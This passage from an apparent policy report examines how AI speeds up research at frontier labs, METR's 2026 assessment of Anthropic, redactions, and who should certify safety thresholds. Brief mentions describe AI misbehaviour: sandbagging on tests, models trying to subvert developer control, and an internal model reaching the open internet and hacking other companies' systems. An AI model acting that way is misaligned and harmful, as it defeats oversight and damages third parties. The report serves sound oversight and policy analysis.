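| Leading survey questions | The questionnaire itself | Neutral wording; follow-up with everyone or nobody | Yes, in early 2026 |
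| Reporting unneeded code | Code grows much faster than results | Graded random sample | Inflated counts, yes; intent, no |
| AI rating its own contribution | People disagree on a blind sample | Blind human check; same rater for every date | In use; error unknown |

Using several independent measures makes gaming harder because a company would have to distort all of them consistently. For instance, a company that credits its speed-up to chips must also show faster growth in chips. The measures need to come from different records, because three indexes built from the same benchmark scores would all move if the company trained on the test questions.

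A plan fixed in advance works only if someone outside the company can prove when it was written and can see the data it applies to. The company could give the plan, the benchmark scores and the survey answers to an outside custodian, who would rerun the calculation without publishing the details. This would address much of Anthropic's worry about helping rivals.

Staff are often the first to know that a figure is misleading, but they may own shares in the company, and a survey of 16 people gives them little anonymity. They should be able to send objections directly to the outside reviewer, who would publish the number and substance of the disagreements without names. METR set a modest example when it wrote that most of the staff on its Anthropic project believed the pace had roughly doubled, and that substantial disagreement remained within the team.

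## The 2026 assessment of acceleration at Anthropic

Anthropic is the only developer whose internal records outsiders have used to compare its pace of progress with its own safety threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from its models automating research as very low. METR then reviewed two of the company's risk reports and spent eleven weeks examining its data. In November, Anthropic declared its threshold met.

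| 2026 | Who | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | The risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research is very low |
| May | METR | The risk is very low, but Anthropic's evidence doesn't establish that |
| August | Anthropic | AI makes research significantly faster, but by less than 2x |
| September | Anthropic | The speed-up is at least 1.5x |
| 5 November | METR | Progress is about twice as fast as before, and the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold |
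| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.2 doesn't meet the threshold, though this is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic | The threshold is met, based on expected progress |

### A sound conclusion on weak evidence

In its February Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Outsiders could check little of this argument because, according to METR's updated review, it relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including Anthropic's own tests of AI research skill, its monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the 16-person staff survey, whose wording leaned towards "no".

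In May, METR agreed that the risk was very low but concluded that Anthropic hadn't shown it. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of the outside tests and public use that followed the release of Opus 4.6.

This kind of evidence arrives too late for a decision about internal use, because no outsider has tested a newly trained model and no customer has tried to automate anything with it. The company's own evidence has to be good enough by itself, and Anthropic's wasn't in February. METR wanted Anthropic to report a better survey, as well as other evidence that would show progress earlier.

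METR published two versions of its review. The first covers the report as Anthropic originally wrote it, and the second accounts for corrections the company was expected to make. METR advised readers to use the first version. This keeps the original argument on record, so a later correction can't make the company's reasoning look better than it was when it made the decision.

### Just under two

By August 2026, Anthropic had said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

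Anthropic gave METR a private version of the same report that was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below 2x, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. The company also said it was plausible that it had exceeded 2x overall. METR derived its 1.97x figure from this version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told the public more than "less than two".

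METR's complaint that the public report understated the acceleration is fair even if "less than two" was accurate, because the public didn't learn that the company thought it was close to the threshold and might already be over it. A government deciding whether to prepare for the threshold would act differently on "probably just under, possibly over" than on "not yet".

In September, Anthropic published a lower bound of 1.5x with Claude Opus 5.5. That bound does not show whether the company had reached 2x, because the true pace could have been 1.6x or 2.5x.

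### Eleven weeks of access

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, said the company had started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating, according to ETV Bharat. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's effort was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and that METR took no payment. At the pace METR eventually estimated, Anthropic made as much progress during the assessment as would have taken about five months at the historical pace.

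The questions were how much faster Anthropic's capabilities were growing, how much of the change was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop the acceleration. Mowshowitz reproduces METR's summary of what it could use:

- benchmark and index scores for internal models, with sample tasks and the amounts that AI agents spent on them
- the history of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, and of how well Anthropic used its chips and data
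- training compute, headcount, and records that credit progress to particular members of staff
- each team's self-reported uplift, counts of code and pull requests, and spending on running AI agents
- internal documents about research that AI had done by itself, and forecasts of a future model's scores
- about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded some particularly sensitive topics

This is most of what an assessor would need to use the methods in the earlier sections. The obvious gap is a controlled trial of staff speed-up, which doesn't appear in METR's summary. In a few cases, Anthropic also withheld information it considered too sensitive.

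Two Anthropic researchers, whom METR believed knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring acceleration, met with METR's team often. They collected data, did some of the analysis and gave feedback. METR would have struggled to interpret the company's records without them, but their involvement meant that employees of the company under assessment produced part of the evidence. METR said it reached its own conclusions, and McCandlish agreed that it had complete independence to do so.

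### The findings

METR's main measure, Anthropic's own capability index, gave the estimate of 1.9x, with an interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* quotes METR's plainer version of the estimate, that Anthropic had made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

METR's overall judgement was about 2x, with a possible range of 1.3x to 3x. It was based partly on evidence METR couldn't publish and applied only to well-specified tasks.

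The result surprised METR's staff. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews' German translation of METR's report, explains that they had thought a large acceleration unlikely before seeing Anthropic's data. They reasoned that discoveries get harder and progress depends on growing compute, so some other input would have had to grow remarkably fast. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. METR's earlier doubts make it less likely that it read the answer it wanted into ambiguous data.

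METR's confidence that computing power had not caused the acceleration applies only to computing power used for training. If the supply of chips for experiments had started growing faster, it could have sped up research without appearing in the training figures, and readers of the public report can't rule that out.

The evidence that AI caused the acceleration came partly from staff. In interviews, they told METR that research was faster mainly because AI assisted people, rather than because it did whole projects alone, although METR saw signs that independent AI work would soon matter more. METR found the interviews, and polls in which staff reported a 12x uplift, consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, but they would also be consistent with a much smaller speedup. With a labour exponent of 0.3, for example, a 12x uplift would make software progress 2.1 times as fast. If software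 normally accounts for half of overall progress, overall progress would then be only about 1.6 times as fast.

METR also looked for limits that might stop the acceleration in the next 12 months and found no significant ones in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data. It wasn't confident in this finding, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. If METR had stopped after a month, it might have published a different conclusion, and any information Anthropic withheld could also have changed its view.

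### How much of the speed-up was due to AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. Progress went from 1x to 1.9x, an increase of 0.9. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, or 0.72, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7x. Splitting the increase on a logarithmic scale gives almost the same answer (1.9^0.8 is 1.67).

The uncertainty in both inputs matters much more than the choice of splitting method. The table shows the pace AI alone would have produced, using the middle and the ends of METR's interval. The 50% column uses the lowest share that still counts as roughly a majority.

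| Measured acceleration | AI's share 50% | AI's share 80% | AI's share 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 1.25x | 1.4x | 1.5x |
| 1.9x | 1.45x | 1.7x | 1.9x |
| 2.8x | 1.9x | 2.4x | 2.8x |

If AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration, the measured acceleration would have to be 2.25x for AI alone to have doubled the pace. The bell-curve assumption that gave a 37% chance of a true pace above 2x gives about a 14% chance of one above 2.25x. A rule that required AI to double progress by itself would probably not have applied to Anthropic in October, while a rule that required only a doubling in which AI played a large part would have had close to an even chance of applying.

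The 1.7x figure also mixes two periods. METR's 80% is AI's share of the acceleration in October 2026, while the 1.9x is an average over the year since October 2025. METR thought other causes had played a large role in late 2025. If AI's share rose steadily from 40% to 80% over the year, it averaged 60%, and AI's contribution to the year's pace was about 1.5x. Its contribution would be larger by the end of the year, and that later figure is what matters for a company deciding what to do next.

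Readers can't check the 80% figure because, as Cotra points out, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the current pace to AI. The public can see that training compute is ruled out as an explanation and that staff feel much faster, but can't derive 80% from those facts. The figure is an informed guess by people who saw the headcount, the efficiency records and the internal analyses, and METR described it as substantially uncertain.

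### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. In return, METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. In the public version, it could state its main conclusions freely and include a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

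| Question | METR's answer | What the public can examine |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster is progress? | About 2x, possibly 1.3x or 3x | Index scores, including those of codenamed unreleased models |
| How much is due to AI? | A majority, perhaps 80% | The finding on training compute, and summaries of polls and interviews |
| Will something stop it? | No clear bottleneck for 12 months | The conclusion, without the analysis |

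Infobae reports METR's view that, as a result, the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than it should for a question this important. Mowshowitz infers that the index is only the part of the case METR was allowed to make, and that the hidden part is stronger. He may be right, since METR called the redacted evidence the most informative. But METR also wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together, so it may not all point the same way.

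McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that helping others go faster would worsen the risks that worried METR, though he said the company was still weighing the decision.

### Reasons to doubt the 1.9x

METR said its estimate might be too low if some growth rates had risen again very recently, if automating more research tasks added further speed, or if the index had understated growth in models' real-world capabilities, as it sometimes had before. It said the estimate might be too high if it had given too little weight to causes other than AI, if progress was faster on tasks that are easy to check than in general, or if Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 had been unusually slow.

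The most important of these limitations is probably that the index covers only well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade. If models are improving twice as fast as before on such tasks and no faster on others, the company's overall progress has accelerated by less than 2x, but the index would not show this.

Naam found a gap between benchmark forecasts and staff tasks at OpenAI and Google, which raises a similar doubt, but Anthropic hasn't published comparable data. The doubt applies more strongly to forecasts of what AI can do than to METR's multiple, which compares Anthropic's benchmark progress with its earlier progress on benchmarks. It would count against the multiple if real-world progress had not accelerated along with the benchmarks. Anthropic could test this by publishing how often its agents finished staff tasks of a given length in, say, October 2025 and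 October 2026.

Another doubt is about the shape of the trend. In the forum post *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's chart in several ways, for example without trend lines or with only Anthropic's largest models. The data seemed to fit a large one-off jump when the Claude Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. dprkay accepts that METR's data rule out a jump with no later acceleration.

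A jump and a faster trend can look alike over a single year. Suppose an index used to rise 15 points a year. Growth at a steady 1.9 times that pace would add 28.5 points in the next year. So would six months at the old pace (7.5 points), a jump of 8.8 points, and six months at 1.63 times the old pace (12.2 points). The following year, the steady trend would add another 28.5 points, while the trend after the jump would add only 24.5.

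The choice between these descriptions matters more for forecasting progress than for recording what happened. In either case, Anthropic's models were 28.5 points better at the end of the year, and its security needed to match them. But a company expecting 1.63x has more time to prepare than one expecting 1.9x. AI may also have contributed to the jump, so excluding the jump from the multiple would not necessarily give a better estimate of AI's effect.

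dprkay also noticed that two of the codenamed models, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3, share dates with public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. On the new trend of about 29 points a year, that is three weeks of progress. dprkay takes them to be different versions of the same pretrained models. If so, METR's trend rests on fewer independent training runs than the number of points on the chart suggests, and the true uncertainty is wider than the published interval. This is a guess from dates on a chart, and METR, which knew how the models were related, may have allowed for it.

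### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

In its review of the August Risk Report, also published on 5 November, METR said only that it was plausible that the July models were past the threshold, and did not declare that Anthropic had crossed it by October.

The next day, Ajeya Cotra judged that METR's findings satisfied Anthropic's policy, which she reduced to two conditions: a doubled pace and AI as a plausible cause. She had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted report. She called the report the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years, because a company whose AI is already doubling its pace may soon have AI that speeds it up more. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

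Most of METR's findings support her reading of the threshold. The reference period was a fast one, AI was probably the main cause, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. The weakest part is the doubling, since 1.9x falls just short of 2x. Her extrapolation has much weaker support because it depends on the acceleration compounding. The public evidence for that is METR's failure to find bottlenecks, and METR had limited confidence in that finding.

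The policy also requires Anthropic's pace to be double what the company would expect without significant help from AI, as well as double its earlier record. Cotra's summary leaves out the first comparison. If 20% of the acceleration came from other causes, Anthropic would now be progressing at about 1.18x without AI, and its actual pace of 1.9x is 1.6 times that. If AI still accounted for 80% of the acceleration, the measured acceleration would have to be 2.67x to meet the condition, which is close to the top of METR's interval. Anthropic may not apply the comparison so strictly. Its policy separately requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, which would be redundant if AI already had to double the pace by itself.

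McCandlish avoided the question in his reply on 5 November. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, that AI was speeding up the company's research, and that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised a report in the coming weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace, its position under its policy, and new steps on safety and security.

That same week, according to Cotra, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it declared the threshold met. Because the declaration rested on expected progress, Anthropic didn't have to settle whether 1.9x was close enough. METR's measurement covered the past year, while Anthropic was deciding about the next year, using forecasts that METR had seen but the public had not.

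## Who certifies that a threshold was crossed

When Anthropic declared its threshold met in November 2026, nobody outside the company had the authority to make that declaration or overturn it. METR had seen much of the evidence, but if Anthropic had announced that the threshold was not met, METR could only have published an objection.

A body that certifies that a threshold was crossed needs to see the evidence, have the power to make the company act, and answer to somebody other than the company. Each current candidate lacks at least one of these.

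| Decider | What it sees | What it can compel | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Everything | Any change inside the company | Its board and shareholders |
| Invited reviewer | What the company hands over | Nothing | Its own board and donors |
| Embedded evaluator | Agreed systems, records and staff | Nothing, though it may publish | Its own board and funders |
| Paid auditor | What the contract covers | Nothing | Its owners, and the client who pays |
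| US government testing centre | What companies volunteer | Nothing at present | The Department of Commerce |
| Regulator or court | What the law lets it demand | Documents and penalties | Legislators and higher courts |

### The developer's own decision

Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the final decision to its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, a post that KSL reports McCandlish now holds. The company has since rewritten the policy, but it still decides for itself whether a threshold has been crossed. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a group of employees makes a recommendation, the chief executive or someone he appoints decides, and a committee of the board can reverse the decision. Google DeepMind refers such decisions to its own governance councils.

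In all three cases, the people who decide whether a costly duty applies work for the company that would have to comply. They also know the most, including what the next model is likely to score. Companies don't always rule in their own favour. In November, for example, Anthropic went further than METR, which had called a crossing only plausible, though nobody could have forced Anthropic to do so.

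OpenAI has had less outside scrutiny on AI self-improvement than on other subjects. Its system card for GPT-5.5 listed outside evaluators for biological and cyber risks and for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. A critic of the framework pointed out that the card listed none for AI self-improvement.

### Reviewers who come by invitation

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the main precedent for outside review of a claim about research automation. They show that an invited reviewer can disagree in public, as METR did in May, but the company sets the limits of the review. In its update to that review, METR noted that it had not examined whether Anthropic was right to leave so much non-public evidence out of the report.

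The autumn assessment went much deeper, but Anthropic could still have chosen not to invite METR, and could choose not to next time. A reviewer who wants to be invited back has a reason to avoid a harsh verdict, even if nobody at the company ever mentions it.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Embedded evaluators work inside the company for months with access like an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model is a poor substitute, because many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model. The pace of research is an extreme case, since no test of one finished model can reveal it.

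Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, but Anthropic moved first. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can demand narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing the redacted material.

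Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture stay off limits to evaluators. Withholding the architecture makes acceleration harder to measure, because a new architecture can account for a large part of a gain in algorithmic efficiency. An evaluator could work around this if Anthropic disclosed how much computation each change saved, without describing the change.

Anthropic is building three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the upper two tiers can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge, and the top tier adds employee-like access. METR is in the top tier, while SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, started in the lowest. Reuters reported, in a story carried by NDTV, that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over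 what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as talks went on.

The embedded programme is also separate from METR's acceleration assessment, which began well before it, as McCandlish said in the statement ETV Bharat reproduced. So Anthropic has made no public promise to repeat that assessment on a schedule.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November with four organisations, and none of them will measure how much AI speeds up the company's research:

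- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and OpenAI expects it to test the company's monitoring as well.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests.
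- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

These are useful projects, but OpenAI's threshold depends on how quickly the company produces a new generation of models, and no outsider has a mandate to check that. Six weeks would also be too short to measure a change in pace, since a company may finish only one model in that time.

The terms give assessors much less access than an employee has. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo, Apollo has to tell the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied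 that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

Limits on publishing what staff say would especially damage an acceleration assessment. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. At Anthropic, staff interviews were among METR's main evidence that AI had caused the speed-up. Under Apollo's terms, METR could not have reported what staff said without Anthropic's formal confirmation or independent evidence.

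Apollo did win some protections. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons, or when sharing it isn't technically feasible, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it makes the company look bad.

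Staff may not speak freely. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes their account.

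### Auditors the company pays

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was a commercial firm. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

The money could solve the staffing problem, but it creates a conflict of interest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the standard that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant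 business with the companies they assess.

Anthropic has acknowledged that pooled or government money would be better than funding its evaluator itself (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). METR avoids company money by relying on donations, but these may not be enough to support a permanent inspectorate that has to compete with AI companies for staff.

### What the law requires

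California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks that cover internal models. According to IFP, neither law requires disclosures specific to automated AI research. Toner and colleagues similarly conclude that SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models do little to make signs of research automation visible.

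| Instrument | Internal use | Outside check | Research acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Covered | State can't independently verify reports | No specific disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act | Covered | State can't independently verify reports | No specific disclosure |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably covered, perhaps not outside the EU | AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models | Little on its indicators |
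| White House accord | Voluntary safety controls | Auditor or evaluator, by choice | No commitment to measure it |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Covered | Confidential reports to the Department of Commerce | Only through reports on catastrophic risk |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (federal bill) | Covered | Mandatory reports | Named as a reason to report |

None of the four adopted instruments sets a threshold on the pace of AI progress or requires companies to measure it. They also leave gaps in what governments learn about other internal events. IFP points out that neither state law would have required OpenAI to disclose an incident in which an internal model reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems.

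SB 53 might cover acceleration indirectly, because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A company that included a 2x acceleration threshold in its framework could face a penalty for ignoring it. However, Anthropic keeps its compliance framework separate from the policy that contains the threshold. A company can therefore put its more ambitious promises in a different document from the one it uses to comply with the law.

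California's 2026 law creates a register of AI auditors, which can help the public learn who they are but doesn't by itself give them access to a company. Illinois's SB 315 provides for yearly audits from 2028, which is too infrequent to catch a doubling early. If an auditor checks a company against its own framework, the company will find it almost impossible to fail a threshold as vague as Google DeepMind's "substantially".

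The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, comes closest to a legal trigger. It would require a report on an internal model that has shown, "when unprompted", that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. Read literally, that could exclude most of the speedup at Anthropic, which staff attributed mainly to AI that assisted people, and so to prompted models. The bill also sets no number for "materially". It would be much more useful if it covered the company's pace of research as well as what a single model does by itself.

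The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. OpenAI cites it as a reason for its embedded programme and describes the commitment as independent assessment of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company could fully meet that commitment without anyone measuring its research speed.

Courts and enforcement agencies can compel evidence, but usually after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control. A lawsuit like that may eventually bring internal records to light, but it is too slow to decide whether a company should strengthen its security this month.

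In the United States, the natural government body to make a faster decision is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models in voluntary partnership with companies. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, a direct line to a senior official, and the ability to place its own staff inside AI companies. CAISI could then see what METR saw without needing donations or a consulting contract. But it would still answer to an administration that, according to KSL, has encouraged AI companies to police themselves.

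### The argument for an independent verdict

The argument for taking the decision away from developers is that it involves a lot of discretion. METR's work at Anthropic showed that reasonable methods can put the same company on either side of a threshold. Someone has to choose the method, and a company that would have to delay its next model if it crossed the threshold has a strong interest in that choice. Who decides would matter much less if thresholds were easy to measure.

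Companies reply that the evidence consists of trade secrets and, as Anthropic said of its redactions, would help rivals go faster. These are good reasons to restrict who sees the evidence, but not to let the company decide whether the threshold was crossed, because an evaluator can read the evidence in confidence and publish only the verdict. Chan and colleagues recommend sharing sensitive metrics only with auditors or a few government officials.

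IFP thinks companies also overstate what is secret. It argues that leading developers in the United States and China probably already understand most industry-wide technical metrics, and that the public interest in how far a company has automated its research outweighs its commercial concerns. It makes an exception for new breakthroughs. Even so, IFP would rely on companies and industry bodies to publish this information voluntarily, and reserve legal mandates for risk management. A company could then stop publishing just when its numbers become alarming.

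Scarce expertise is a constraint, though a smaller one than it seems. METR's assessment took about 27.5 person-weeks. At that rate, assessing three companies four times a year would take 330 person-weeks, the work of seven or eight people. Repeat assessments should be quicker because the evaluators would already know the records. The harder part is finding seven or eight people who understand frontier training, own no shares in the companies, and can be spared from other work. METR is already evaluating Anthropic and OpenAI while investigating incidents.

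A more serious objection is that companies might become less candid. They were fairly open with METR when its findings had no automatic consequences. If an outside verdict could delay a training run, they would have a reason to volunteer less and let lawyers decide what evaluators see. Participants at the Georgetown workshop who had worked in government praised companies' willingness to share information informally, and Toner and colleagues warn that strict disclosure laws could make companies more guarded and lock in indicators that go out of date.

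The proposal combines several channels. Companies would give detailed, sensitive information to the government and a more general account to the public. Informal requests, invited testimony and voluntary partnerships would continue, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to compel disclosure if these failed. New whistleblower protections would cover dangerous conduct that isn't illegal, which most existing protections don't. The workshop reached no agreement on how much should be mandatory, so these remain options.

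### A procedure that could work

No developer or government follows the procedure set out here, but companies have already accepted several of its terms individually. They haven't agreed to let someone else pick the evaluator or to face consequences from the verdict, and those two terms probably need a law.

A government body such as CAISI would keep a list of qualified evaluators and assign one to each company for two years. Companies would pay into a common fund in proportion to their spending on computation, and the fund would pay the evaluators, so that no evaluator's income depended on the company it evaluates. Rotating evaluators limits their temptation to stay on good terms with a company, but some knowledge is lost at each handover.

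The company would keep a standing file and update it within a week of finishing each large model. Toner and colleagues mark three indicators as both especially valuable and feasible to collect now: how well models do tasks that take people a long time, measurements of research progress such as algorithmic efficiency, and researchers' own impressions. For a threshold on pace, the file would also need:

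- scores and end-of-training dates for every large model, released or not
- the training computation of each model, and how much each change to the training recipe saved
- headcount and the split of computing power between experiments, training and AI agents
- the company's own forecasts, with the dates on which it made them

The evaluator would hold the file under seal, and the calculation would be fixed in advance. The evaluator would choose whom to interview, and the company could not attend the interviews or limit them to a list of approved staff. METR has proposed private interviews as a standard term. Customer data and legal advice can stay off limits, as they do at Anthropic, because the evaluator doesn't need them to measure pace.

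Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify the safety claims a developer makes. For acceleration thresholds, that works only if the company doesn't write the claim, since Anthropic's "less than a factor of 2" would have passed such a check. The evaluator should publish its estimate of the acceleration multiple with a range, AI's probable share of the acceleration, and the probability that the pace exceeds the threshold. A rule written beforehand would set how high that probability must be to trigger each duty. The evaluator would then judge only the evidence, and elected officials or whoever writes the framework would decide how cautious to be.

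The company could redact any evidence, but not the four published results or the evaluator's account of what the evaluator couldn't see or publish. Anthropic accepted much of this for METR's assessment. At least one government official should also get the complete version, to check whether a redaction protects a method or hides something embarrassing. If the company withholds important records from the evaluator, the evaluator would report that it can't rule out a crossing, and the company would count as over the threshold until it provides them.

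Deadlines have to be short because progress continues while people deliberate. Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 March. It updates the file by 8 March, the evaluator publishes a provisional verdict by 7 April and a final one by 30 May, and any appeal ends by 29 June. If duties began only after the appeal, a company moving at twice the historical rate would already have made progress that would take eight months at the historical rate. Logging and security duties should begin with the provisional verdict, after about two and a half months of progress by the same measure, and only a delay to training should wait for the final verdict.

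An appeal would go to three experts. The company would name one, the government body would name another, and those two would choose the chair. They would work from the sealed file as it stood at the time of the verdict, since a company that could add records afterwards would add the favourable ones. Employees should also be able to appeal confidentially against a finding that the threshold was not crossed. Duties already in force would continue during an appeal, so a company could not buy time by filing one.
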